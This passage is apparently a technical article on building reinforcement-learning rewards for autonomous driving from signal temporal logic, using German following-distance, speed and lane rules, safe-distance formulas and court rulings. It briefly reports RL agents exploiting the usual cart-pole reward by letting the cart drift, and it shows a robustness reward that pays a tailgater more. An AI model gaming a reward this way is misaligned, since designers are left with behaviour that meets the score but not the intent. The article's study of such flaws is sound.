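# Turning driving rules into rewards with temporal logic: following distance, speed and lane rules

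## Rewards, driving rules and a logic for signals over time

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. In autonomous driving, the program, or agent, controls a car in a simulator, receives a number called a reward after every decision, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that collects the most reward. The reward's designer has to account for traffic rules as well as comfort and arriving on time. Many traffic rules concern time. For example, a driver may come close to another car for a moment but not for long, and may use the left lane to pass but not to cruise. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating such rules, and signal temporal logic (STL) is the one that deals with measured quantities such as speeds and gaps. A reward can be built from an STL formula, though researchers disagree about how to do this.

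Following distance shows why a logic for signals over time is useful. Suppose the ego vehicle, the car that the agent controls, receives a penalty of 1 for every second it spends less than 20 metres behind another car. If another car cuts into the gap in front, the ego vehicle is too close through no fault of its own, and a human driver in its place would not do much about it. According to Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating Driver Relaxation into Factory Adaptive Cruise Control to Reduce Lane-Change Disruptions*, people accept spacings far below their usual ones after a cut-in or a lane change and open them up again over some 20 to 30 seconds, a process known as relaxation. *Passing Rates to Measure Relaxation and Impact of Lane-Changing in Congestion* gives a figure of about 15 seconds, based on vehicle trajectories at two freeway sites. Keane and Gao (2019), in *A formulation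 of the relaxation phenomenon for lane changing dynamics*, show the same behaviour in recordings of congested traffic on Interstate 80, where vehicles merging from an on-ramp left abnormally short gaps but speeds did not drop at once.

Under the per-second penalty, a twenty-second relaxation receives a total penalty of 20. An agent can reduce that total by braking hard or by never merging. The sum also treats twenty separate one-second approaches the same as one twenty-second spell of tailgating, although few people would call them equally bad.

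Penalizing only collisions has the opposite problem. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simplest implementation of safety and point out that near-collisions then score the same as much safer driving. An agent that follows at five metres and happens not to crash receives no penalty. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, complain that designers have long treated safety this way and so left the risky actions before a crash out of the reward.

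As a partial fix, some designers penalise a short time headway (the gap divided by the follower's speed, in seconds) or a short time to collision (the seconds left until impact if nobody changes speed). The 2024 review favours time to collision because a short headway does not necessarily mean the situation is critical. But if two cars are five metres apart and travelling at the same speed, time to collision predicts no impact, however long the tailgating lasts. Neither quantity, measured at a single instant, shows how long a car has been following too closely.

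### What the agent learns from

Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) set up the learning problem in the standard way in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*. One of their test beds is highway-env, a small traffic simulator. At each time step, the agent observes a state, which in highway-env is the position and speed of the ego vehicle and of the four closest vehicles in front of it. The agent then picks an action: turn left, turn right, idle, go faster or go slower. The simulator moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that depends on the old state, the action and the new state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state until a terminal state, such as a crash, or some other stopping condition.

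The original highway-env reward has two terms, one for speed and one for collisions. Other designers use more terms in much the same form. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that driving rewards are typically a weighted linear combination of separate attributes.

The agent maximises the expected sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1. Gómez Ruiz and her co-authors train with $\gamma = 0.99$, so a penalty 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of its full size, and a penalty of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 100.

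How does the agent find a good policy? Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, looked at around 100 papers that use the CARLA driving simulator and found that more than 80 per cent rely on model-free methods, which learn from experience without building an explicit model of how traffic behaves. Q-learning is the plainest of these. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, which yields reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, it applies the rule that Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, write as

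$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ controls how far the old estimate moves towards the term in brackets, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The rule uses only quantities from a single step, so it doesn't take into account what happened ten seconds ago.

That is fine as long as the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. If the state also captures the traffic well enough to predict what comes next, the agent can choose its action from the current state alone and do as well as it would if it also used earlier history.

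A rule about duration breaks the assumption. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving 15 metres behind another car at the same speed. Another car may have just cut in, or the ego vehicle may have been following that closely for half a minute. An agent that observes only positions and speeds can't distinguish these cases, so Q-learning keeps a single estimate that blends the two. The agent therefore can't learn to tolerate the cut-in while avoiding the tailgating.

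Aksaray and her colleagues give a simpler example. The task is to make a quantity $x$ exceed 3 at least once before a deadline, and $x$ is currently 2. One step before the deadline, the agent should head straight for the target, but at the start it may well do better to go elsewhere first. The best action can therefore differ even when the state is the same. According to Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, history-dependent rewards can destabilise learning and even make it diverge, particularly for Q-learning and for actor-critic methods, which train a policy alongside a value estimate. The usual solution is to add some memory of the past to the state, and how much memory is needed depends on the rule.

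### Statements about stretches of time

An STL formula starts from predicates. A predicate is a yes-or-no test on the present state, such as "the gap is over 20 metres", and formally it compares some function of the state with a constant. The words "and", "or" and "not" combine predicates in the ordinary way. Three temporal operators then bring in time, each with a window $[a,b]$ that counts from the moment of evaluation:

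- Always$_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ holds if $\varphi$ holds at every moment between $a$ and $b$ from now.
- Eventually$_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ holds if $\varphi$ holds at one or more moments in that window.
- $\varphi$ until$_{[a,b]}\,\psi$ holds if $\psi$ holds at some moment in the window and $\varphi$ holds from now up to that moment.

A speed limit gives about the shortest useful formula. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, write it as always$_{[0,T]}\,(v < v_{\max})$, where $v$ is the ego vehicle's speed and $T$ is the length of the drive. Their example of "until" is a driver who must stay below 25 miles per hour until the sign that ends a work zone.

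Time windows let a formula distinguish a brief condition from a sustained one. In highway-env, Gómez Ruiz and her co-authors define a predicate that is true when a car is in front and too close, and they describe always$_{[0,10]}$ of that predicate as "Too close for too long". Nine steps of closeness are not enough to make it true. Operators can also be nested, as in their formula eventually$_{[0,85]}$ always$_{[0,15]}\,(v > 25)$, which holds if, at some point in the next 85 steps, the ego vehicle begins a 15-step period in which its speed stays above 25.

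The horizon of a formula is the length of signal that is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. Aksaray and her colleagues compute it from the inside out. A predicate has horizon 0. "Always" and "eventually" add the upper end of their window to the horizon of the formula inside them. "And" and "or" take the larger horizon of their two parts, and "not" leaves the horizon unchanged. So "too close for too long" has horizon 10, and the nested speed formula has horizon 85 + 15 = 100. The difference matters a lot if the learner is supposed to get feedback at every step.

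### Robustness, and a trace worked by hand

A true-or-false verdict treats a gap of 19.9 metres and a gap of 2 metres as equal violations of a 20-metre rule. Robustness replaces the verdict with a number that is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and whose size measures the margin. For the predicate "gap above 20", the robustness is the gap minus 20. "Not" flips the sign. "And" takes the minimum of its parts because every part must hold, and "always" takes the minimum over its time window for the same reason. "Or" takes the maximum of its parts, and "eventually" takes the maximum over its window.

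Here are eight gaps in metres, one reading per second, from an imaginary cut-in:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 25 | 22 | 18 | 15 | 14 | 16 | 19 | 23 |
| Gap minus 20 | 5 | 2 | −2 | −5 | −6 | −4 | −1 | 3 |

Over the whole trace, "always above 20" has robustness −6, the smallest number in the bottom row, which means the trace breaks this rule by six metres. "Eventually above 20" has robustness +5, the largest number in the row, so the trace meets that rule by five metres.

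The robustness of "$\varphi$ until $\psi$" is the highest score of any moment in the window, where a moment's score is the smaller of two numbers: the robustness of $\psi$ at that moment and the worst robustness of $\varphi$ up to then. For example, "the gap stays above 10 metres until, between seconds 3 and 7, it is above 20 metres" roughly describes a decent recovery. The gap exceeds 20 metres inside that window only at second 7, by 3 metres. The narrowest gap up to then was 14 metres, which is 4 metres above the required 10. The smaller of 3 and 4 is 3, so the formula holds with robustness +3.

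Donzé and Maler state in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* that the verdict stays the same if every quantity under test changes by less than the size of the robustness at every moment. This is useful when sensors are noisy. In the example, no measurement error under 6 metres could turn the "always" violation into compliance.

The −6 comes entirely from second 4. A trace that dips to 14 metres for one second and a trace that stays at 14 metres throughout both score −6, so the score for this "always" formula doesn't distinguish a cut-in from tailgating. Donzé and Maler illustrated this problem with three signals that satisfy the same "eventually" formula to the same degree, although one is positive for much of the window, one has a brief spike and one almost misses the deadline. They proposed a separate time robustness, which measures how far events can shift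 in time before the formula's truth value changes.

The other solution is to put the duration into the formula. "At some point the gap stays under 20 for four seconds" becomes eventually$_{[0,3]}$ always$_{[0,4]}\,(\text{gap} < 20)$. The margins now have the opposite sign, because the predicate is true when the gap is small. Starting from second 2 they are 2, 5, 6, 4 and 1, with minimum 1. Every other start includes a reading above 20, which makes its minimum negative. The formula therefore holds, with robustness +1. If the requirement is five seconds instead, written eventually$_{[0,2]}$ always$_{[0,5]}$, the best start yields −2 and the formula correctly fails.

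The same calculation shows a problem with Markovian rewards. The four-second spell is complete at second 6, when the gap is 19 metres and widening. An agent that receives only that reading cannot detect that it has just followed closely for four seconds, so it would treat a penalty at that moment as a penalty for a nearly adequate gap.

### Where the ideas came from

STL and the robustness rules above both originated outside work on learning agents. Maler and Ničković introduced STL in 2004 for checking simulation traces. One of their later examples, from electronics, requires that after a trigger rises, a signal settle below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. Donzé and Maler gave the robustness rules in 2010 and describe them as a simple reformulation of an earlier measure from Fainekos and Pappas's *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*.

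Researchers began using robustness as a reward in 2016. The Q-learning paper by Aksaray and her colleagues appeared in September. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) followed in December and described teaching a Baxter robot to place a slice of toast. Li and his colleagues gave the robustness as a reward only at the end of each attempt, because it depends on the whole trajectory. Instead of STL, they used a related logic that does not require time windows, since a robot putting a beer in the fridge has no natural deadline. This suits driving less well, because "too long" means little in a driving rule until someone picks a number of seconds.

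There are four competing views on how to turn driving rules into rewards. One is to use robustness, the degree to which a rule is satisfied, as the reward. Gómez Ruiz and her co-authors instead use short formulas to detect events such as prolonged closeness, and a reward machine (a small finite-state machine that gives rewards on its transitions) to apply a fixed penalty for each event. A third view is to rank the rules in a rulebook. In an example from Mehdipour and colleagues, clearance to pedestrians ranks above staying in lane, which ranks above the speed limit. The fourth is to reward outcomes, such as arriving without a crash, rather than rule-following, because rewards that hint at good behaviour can backfire. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives the example of a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from someone who is acting unpredictably.

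## How following-distance, speed and lane rules are written as formulas

Section 4 of Germany's road traffic regulations, the StVO, requires a gap that is normally large enough to stop behind the car ahead even if it brakes suddenly, as paraphrased by BGN, a statutory accident insurer. German law doesn't give car drivers a distance in metres, and people manage without one. But a program that rewards an agent for obeying the rule needs a distance in metres at every moment, and its designer also has to decide what happens when another driver shortens the gap.

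In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, worked this out for German motorways. They think the law is vague for a reason: courts must be able to judge cases on thin evidence. An autonomous car records the traffic around it, so it can check an exact rule. They get from statute to formula in four steps:

1. They extract everything relevant from the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers.
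2. They rewrite it as concrete sentences in ordinary language, including when each rule applies, so that lawyers can check the result before any mathematics starts. One provision may split here. Section 4(1) covers both the distance between vehicles and the reasons for which a driver may brake, and it became two rules.
3. They define predicates, such as "in the same lane", in a form that other rules can reuse.
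4. They combine the predicates into a temporal-logic formula that matches the sentence from step 2.

They use metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. It has the same "always" and "eventually" operators with time windows, but it works on ready-made true-or-false statements instead of measured quantities. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff point out in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that the older linear temporal logic would not have been enough because it cannot express a duration. Two further operators refer to the past. Once$_{[0,b]}\,\varphi$ holds if $\varphi$ was true at some moment in the last $b$ seconds, and "previously $\varphi$" holds if $\varphi$ was true one time step ago.

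### The safe-distance rule, piece by piece

The rule on following distance has the label R_G1. In words, the ego vehicle must keep a safe distance to every vehicle ahead in its lane, so that it would hit none of them even if one or several suddenly stopped. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the ego vehicle must restore the safe distance within a set time $t_c$ from the start of the cut-in. The formula is

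$$\text{always}\big(\text{same lane} \land \text{in front} \land \lnot\,\text{once}_{[0,t_c]}(\text{cut-in} \land \text{previously}\,\lnot\,\text{cut-in}) \Rightarrow \text{safe distance}\big).$$

Everything before the arrow describes when the duty applies. The other vehicle must share a lane with the ego vehicle, and its rear bumper must be ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper. The third condition, the tolerance, suspends the duty for a vehicle that began to cut in within the last $t_c$ seconds, which Maierhofer and his co-authors set to 3 seconds. A vehicle is cutting in while it occupies more than one lane, including the ego vehicle's, and is moving towards the ego vehicle's lane. "Cut-in now, but not one step ago" marks the moment a cut-in begins.

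The three seconds start when the other car first overlaps the ego vehicle's lane, so a slow lane change uses up some of that time before the car has finished moving over. The ego vehicle gets this time only when another car cuts in. If the ego vehicle itself merges into a short gap, as human drivers often do when joining dense traffic from a ramp, it violates the rule immediately. It also gets no extra time when the gap becomes too short because the car in front brakes.

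### How many metres are safe

The predicate "safe distance" hides most of the physics. A car that brakes at a constant rate $b$ from speed $v$ needs $v/b$ seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed, so it covers $v^2/2b$. The follower also covers $vt$ during its reaction time $t$, before it starts to brake. If the leader drives at speed $u$ and brakes at rate $B$, it covers $u^2/2B$. The gap has to make up the difference:

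$$d_{\text{safe}} = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{u^2}{2B}.$$

Maierhofer and his co-authors assume that the leader can brake harder than the follower. The formula compares only the cars' final positions, which is enough under this assumption because a gap that shrinks keeps shrinking until both cars stop. If the follower could brake harder, the cars might collide before stopping, and the formula would not detect it.

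Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The follower has a reaction time of 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower needs 30 + 75 = 105 metres to stop and the leader needs 56.25, so the safe distance is 48.75 metres. BG Verkehr, another German accident insurer, recommends two rules of thumb for open roads, and both give longer distances. A two-second headway is 60 metres, and half the speedometer reading in km/h, taken as metres, is 54.

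The rules of thumb ignore the leader's speed, although they look stricter. If the leader drives at only 20 m/s, its stopping distance falls to 25 metres and the safe distance rises to 80, while the two-second headway stays at 60. A time headway is therefore cautious in steady traffic but too short for a car closing in on a slower one. When both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the two braking terms cancel and only the reaction distance is left, here 30 metres. The Austrian Supreme Court, in OGH (1967), considered a gap of about that length generally sufficient.

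The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed reaction time and braking. For their evaluation, Maierhofer and his co-authors chose a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the following car and 10.5 m/s² for the car in front. With both cars at 30 m/s, these values give a safe distance of about 11 metres, or a headway of less than 0.4 seconds.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed a more pessimistic distance in 2017 as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for safe behaviour by autonomous vehicles. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, give it as

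$$d_{\text{RSS}} = \max\!\left(0,\; v\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{u^2}{2B}\right).$$

Here $\rho$ is the reaction time. The follower is assumed to accelerate at its maximum rate $a$ throughout that time and then brake at only a comfortable rate $b$, while the leader brakes as hard as it can. With $a = 0$, the expression reduces to the earlier one, apart from the floor at zero. With $a = 2$ m/s², the distance in the example above rises from 48.75 metres to about 60. Reimann and his co-authors use $\rho = 0.6$ s, with $a = 5$, $b = 6$ and $B = 8$ m/s². They chose $b$ so that the distance roughly matches the half-the-speedometer rule. At 108 km/h, their values give 53.4 metres and the rule gives 54.

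RSS also sets a minimum sideways distance. In the definition that Reimann and his co-authors use, two vehicles are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. This test can apply to a car drifting over from the next lane, whereas R_G1 doesn't apply to that car until it crosses the line. However, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object that the RSS rules have no legal basis because they were not derived from national law.

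### Speed, traffic flow and passing on the right

The speed rule, R_G3, combines four limits with "and", so the lowest one binds:

- The limit on the signs. If the car occupies several lanes with different limits, the lowest counts.
- The highest speed from which the car could still stop within its field of view, which the evaluation sets at 200 metres.
- The limit for the type of vehicle, for example 80 km/h for a truck.
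- The highest speed from which the car can still slow down for an upcoming lower limit without braking abruptly, which here means harder than 2 m/s².

Each limit can be checked from the present moment alone, so the formula is "always" followed by four comparisons. Exceeding any limit, even for a single reading, violates the formula.

R_G4 sets the opposite duty, not to hold up traffic. Unless a slow vehicle is in front, the ego vehicle must drive less than 15 m/s below the highest speed open to it. On a motorway without a limit, the rule uses a suggested speed of 36.66 m/s (132 km/h), so a car must stay above 78 km/h. The suggested speed is close to the 130 km/h that Germany officially recommends and that a court in Koblenz associated with an "ideal driver", as reported by the Deutscher Anwaltverein, the German bar association. For a truck with a limit of 80 km/h, the threshold is 26 km/h,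 so the rule barely constrains trucks.

The lane rule R_I2 forbids the ego vehicle from driving faster than a vehicle alongside it on the left, with three exceptions. The ego vehicle may pass a queue, slow-moving traffic or congestion to its left if it is less than 20 km/h faster. It may also be faster if a broad lane marking separates the two vehicles, or if it is on an access ramp beside freely flowing traffic.

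The first exception shows how parameter values can change a rule. A vehicle is in a queue if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane are travelling at 60 km/h or less. The tests for slow-moving traffic and congestion are the same, except that the limits are 30 km/h and 10 km/h. With these values, any vehicle that meets either of those tests also meets the queue test, so the two extra terms have no effect.

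### What recorded drivers did

Maierhofer and his co-authors checked the formulas against more than 2,500 vehicle trajectories, each several seconds long, mostly from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

| Rule | Subject | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|---|
| R_G1 | Safe distance | 62.92% |
| R_G2 | No unnecessary hard braking | 94.93% |
| R_G3 | Speed limits | 77.92% |
| R_G4 | Traffic flow | 99.79% |
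| R_I2 | Not faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
| All evaluated rules | | 36.56% |

Three more rules, on stopping, on turning or reversing, and on leaving an emergency lane, scored 100 per cent because the situations they cover never came up.

Very few vehicles can have broken more than one rule, because 63 per cent broke at least one and the shares that broke each rule add up to only about 65 per cent. Those who followed too closely and those who drove too fast were mostly different people. One likely reason is that a driver stuck behind another car has little chance to speed.

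The result for R_G1 is harder to interpret. More than a third of vehicles broke the rule, although it requires a gap of only 11 metres when both cars are travelling at 108 km/h. Some were probably closing in on slower traffic, which requires a larger gap. With the same parameters, a car at 36 m/s behind one at 30 m/s needs about 33 metres. The short recordings may also have contributed, because "once" can't cover events before the first frame. A driver would therefore appear to be tailgating if another car had cut in two seconds before the recording began. The published figures also count vehicles rather than seconds, and a single frame is enough for a violation, so they don't distinguish a brief lapse from a habit, as a reward for following distance must.

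### Three ways to forgive a short violation

In this example, the ego vehicle is "close" when the gap is under 20 metres. The threshold is fixed to keep the example simple, but any safe distance could replace it. A designer who wants to let the vehicle be close for short periods can limit how long each period lasts, set a deadline for restoring the gap, or cap the total time spent close.

The first option is always $\lnot$ always$_{[0,3]}$ close, which forbids being close for three unbroken seconds. Reimann and his co-authors define danger in the same way, as an RSS violation that lasts for a minimum time. They tried minimums of zero and 0.6 seconds.

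R_G1 uses the second option. A cut-in suspends the following-distance duty for three seconds, and the gap must be adequate at every moment after that. The simpler formula "whenever close, then eventually within three seconds not close" is equivalent to the first option, because a car violates it only by staying close for three unbroken seconds. To require a real recovery, the formula needs either a trigger such as the cut-in or a requirement that the gap stay open for a while once it has reopened.

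None of the operators adds up time, so a cap on total time needs something more, such as a new signal $c$ that counts how many of the last ten readings had the car close to the one ahead. The designer can then require always $(c \le 5)$.

The three traces below show how the options differ. Each has one reading per second, with gaps in metres. In each trace, a car cuts in at second 1. In the third, that car leaves the lane at second 5 and another immediately cuts in.

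| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering gap | 25 | 15 | 17 | 21 | 18 | 16 | 21 | 17 | 18 | 22 |
| Slow recovery | 25 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
| Two cut-ins | 25 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 21 |

The wavering driver satisfies the limit on consecutive close readings, with never more than two in a row, but breaks the other two rules. The gap is short again at second 5, after the recovery rule's grace period has ended at second 4, and the six close readings exceed the cap. The driver who recovers slowly has only five close readings, which is within the cap, but they exceed the limit on consecutive readings, and the last comes one second after the recovery deadline. The driver who faces two cut-ins is close for eight readings in a row but still satisfies the recovery rule, because each cut-in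 starts a new three-second grace period.

So each trace satisfies exactly one rule, and each satisfies a different one. I doubt most people would blame the third driver, which is a reason to prefer the recovery rule for cut-ins. When the ego vehicle causes the tailgating, a cap on total time is harder to evade than a limit on each unbroken spell, which the vehicle can easily evade by opening the gap for an instant.

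### How long is too long in law

German courts have faced the same choice. According to Haufe's *A. Sicherheitsabstand*, a legal reference work, they blame a driver only if the gap was too short for more than a passing moment. A driver is not at fault, for instance, if the gap was briefly too short only because the car in front suddenly braked or changed lanes. R_G1 makes an exception for the lane change but not for the braking, so on this point it is stricter than the courts.

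German courts disagree about how long a following-distance violation must last. The higher regional court in Hamm has required at least 3 seconds or 140 metres. Courts in Zweibrücken and Stuttgart have required 150 to 200 metres, while those in Koblenz and Oldenburg accept even a brief violation. At 108 km/h, a car covers 140 metres in 4.7 seconds and 200 metres in 6.7. Covering the same distance takes less time at higher speeds, so a formula with a fixed time window can't exactly reproduce a threshold in metres.

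BGN requires drivers to restore the minimum distance within 3 seconds of a cut-in on the motorway, by braking promptly but gently. This time limit matches $t_c$ in R_G1. The 3 seconds from Hamm are different because they set how long a violation must last before it counts, regardless of who caused it.

Three seconds is much less than the 15 to 30 that human drivers take to return to their usual spacing, though their usual spacing may be well above the minimum. Whether an agent can meet the deadline depends on the distance formula. Suppose a car cuts in at 30 m/s, leaving a gap of 15 metres, and the ego vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² for three seconds. The ego vehicle slows to 24 m/s and the gap grows to 24 metres. With the reaction time and brakes of the earlier example, the safe distance drops from 48.75 metres to 15.75, so the new gap is more than enough. Under a two-second headway rule, the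 ego vehicle would still need 48 metres.

The law also separates the distance drivers should keep from the distance below which they are punished. According to Haufe, drivers should keep a distance in metres of half their speedometer reading, and fines begin only below half of that, so at 108 km/h the two distances are 54 and 27 metres. Above 100 km/h, a gap under three tenths of the half-speedometer distance normally brings a one-month driving ban. At 108 km/h that threshold is 16.2 metres, so a human driver who kept the 11 metres that satisfy R_G1 with its published parameters would normally be banned for a month.

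Duration also matters when a court decides whether a driver acted intentionally. *Annahme von Vorsatz bei Unterschreitung des erforderlichen Abstandes* (2019), a ruling by Bavaria's supreme court (BayObLG), concerns a driver who stayed about 19 metres behind another car at 129 km/h for about 300 metres of motorway. A lower court had found intent, but the BayObLG found only negligence, because a car covers 300 metres so quickly at that speed (in a little over 8 seconds) that a momentary lapse of attention remained possible. It cut the fine from 360 to 160 euros but left the one-month driving ban in place.

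Pressure from the car behind is normally no defence for following too closely. In BayObLG's *Unbeachtlicher Einwand gegen Bußgeld wegen Unterschreitung des Sicherheitsabstands* (2024), the court rejected that excuse for cases where the car ahead had neither braked suddenly nor changed lanes unexpectedly. A formula that follows this case law needs a term for the behaviour of the car ahead but not for that of the car behind.

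### Two more rules, with their thresholds

"Do not drive fast near a hazard for long" has no ready-made legal formula. One way to write it is

$$\text{always}\;\lnot\,\text{always}_{[0,T]}\,(d < D \,\land\, v > V),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the hazard and $v$ the ego vehicle's speed. The designer has to choose the distance $D$ that counts as near, the speed $V$ that counts as high and the duration $T$ that counts as sustained, and also has to decide what a hazard is.

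These choices depend on each other. If the hazard is stationary and $d$ counts only the approach, the rule can never be broken unless $V \times T$ is smaller than $D$. The values $D = 50$ metres, $V = 20$ m/s and $T = 3$ seconds sound reasonable but fail this condition. A car that stays above 20 m/s for three seconds covers more than 60 metres, so it cannot spend all that time within 50 metres of the hazard. For a stationary obstacle in the lane, the safe-distance formula with a leader speed of zero may work better. It gives 105 metres at 30 m/s in the earlier example and needs no duration.

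"Keep right unless overtaking" is not among the nine rules that Maierhofer and his co-authors tabulate, but their predicates supply some of the parts. A possible version is

$$\text{always}\;\lnot\,\text{always}_{[0,T]}\,(\lnot\,\text{rightmost lane} \,\land\, \text{room on the right} \,\land\, \lnot\,\text{overtaking}).$$

It has five thresholds:

- $T$, how long the ego vehicle may stay out after it could have moved back.
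- $D_f$ and $D_r$, the free space ahead and behind that counts as room in the lane to the right.
- $D_o$, how far ahead in that lane a slower vehicle may be for the ego vehicle to count as overtaking it.
- $\delta$, how much slower that vehicle has to be.

$D_o$ probably affects behaviour the most. At 500 metres, the ego vehicle can cruise in the left lane because of a single distant truck, while at 30 metres it has to move back to the right lane at every gap between trucks.

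German law offers a reference point for $\delta$, since it permits overtaking only at a substantially higher speed than the other vehicle's. In BayObLG's *Feststellungsanforderungen für LKW-Überholverstoß anlässlich sog. „Elefantenrennens“* (2024), a case about trucks that overtake each other very slowly, the court put the usual threshold at a difference of 10 km/h, which it equated with 45 seconds of overtaking at 80 km/h. A designer could use 10 km/h as $\delta$ or add the 45 seconds as a separate limit, always $\lnot$ always$_{[0,45]}$ overtaking. The trial court had convicted the driver for taking more than a minute, but the BayObLG overturned the judgment, partly because nobody had established whether the police witness had counted the seconds, looked at a clock or guessed.

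## Paying the agent the degree to which it satisfies a rule

The most direct way to turn a formula into a reward is to use the formula's robustness as the reward. Under a 20-metre rule, a car following at 12 metres scores −8, and dropping back to 15 metres raises its score to −5. A flat penalty for breaking the rule is the same at both distances, so an agent that has only ever tailgated can't learn from it that 15 metres is an improvement.

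Li and colleagues argued for robustness by comparing it with hand-written rewards. In one task, a simulated three-joint arm must reach a goal without touching two obstacles. The hand-written reward is $-c_1$ times the distance to the goal plus $c_2$ times the distances to the obstacles. What the arm learns depends on the ratio of $c_1$ to $c_2$, which the task does not determine. The robustness of "eventually reach the goal and stay there, and always keep clear of the obstacles" has no such coefficients. A positive robustness score also guarantees that the formula holds, whereas a weighted sum can be high just because one term outweighs another.

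Another advantage for traffic rules is that lawyers can check the plain-language version of a rule such as R_G1, and taking the reward directly from the matching formula keeps the agent from training on a looser version. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, add that a yes-or-no verdict is too coarse for some rules because it can't capture how badly a slow car impedes traffic or make allowance for briefly exceeding a speed limit to avoid an obstacle.

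### From whole episodes to short segments

Li and his co-authors compared robustness with hand-written rewards on the arm. In the simple task, a well-tuned hand-written reward did about as well as robustness. In a harder task, the arm had to visit three goals in a fixed order among three obstacles. Robustness did much better there, and the arm learned nothing useful from a reward with fixed amounts for goals and collisions. The comparison somewhat favours robustness, because the researchers scored every agent by robustness, including those trained on other rewards.

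The agent received the robustness as a reward only once, at the end of each attempt, so every action in the attempt shared the same credit or blame. If it broke the rule once during a one-minute drive, it would receive one negative number and need many more drives to learn which of its actions had caused it.

*Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2019) addressed this by cutting the trajectory into short slices. For a rule of the form "always $\varphi$", the reward at each time step is the robustness of $\varphi$ computed from that step to the end of its slice. A moment of tailgating then lowers the reward only for steps near it.

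Balakrishnan and Deshmukh first tested their method on the cart-pole problem, in which an agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. The usual reward is 1 for every step in which the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2 units of the centre. Agents often exploit this by letting the cart drift slowly, since the episode ends before the cart goes out of bounds. Their formula set tighter limits and required the cart to eventually almost stop. With slices of 15 steps, their agent kept the pole up for longer than an agent trained with the usual reward, from early in training.

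The second test was a simulated drone, and again the agent trained with the formula learned faster than one trained with a hand-tuned reward. The formula required the drone to get within 5 centimetres of a target in five seconds. Each slice was 100 steps of 5 milliseconds, or half a second, so it usually ended long before the deadline. This does little harm when the drone only has to get closer, but a rule against tailgating for three seconds would need slices at least that long, because a shorter slice can't contain the whole violation.

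### One instant decides the score

Classical robustness uses minimums and maximums, so a single reading can set the whole score. Suppose a designer writes "too close for too long" as always$_{[0,10]}\,(\text{gap} < 20)$ and rewards the agent with the robustness of its negation. With one reading per second, the window has eleven readings. An agent that follows at 5 metres for ten readings and at 21 metres for one receives +1, while an agent that stays at 19.9 metres throughout receives −0.1.

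The tailgater therefore earns more. It also has no reason to improve, because widening the ten short gaps from 5 metres to 15 would leave the score at +1.

This ranking comes partly from the formula. The tailgater satisfies it and the steady driver violates it, so any score that is positive when the formula is satisfied and negative when it is violated must rank the tailgater higher. A designer who dislikes the ranking can change the formula, for example by capping the total time spent close to the car ahead, or accept a score whose sign is sometimes wrong.

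Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, accept scores with the wrong sign. Their main concern is shadowing. When a formula joins several requirements with "and", its score is the minimum of their scores, so improving one requirement changes the formula's score only if that requirement had the lowest score. A hopping robot that has to move forward and stay upright gets no extra reward for moving faster while its score for staying upright is the lower of the two.

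They replace the minimum of $n$ scores $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_n$ with

$$A = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i - \delta\,\text{erf}(\mu\delta)}{n},$$

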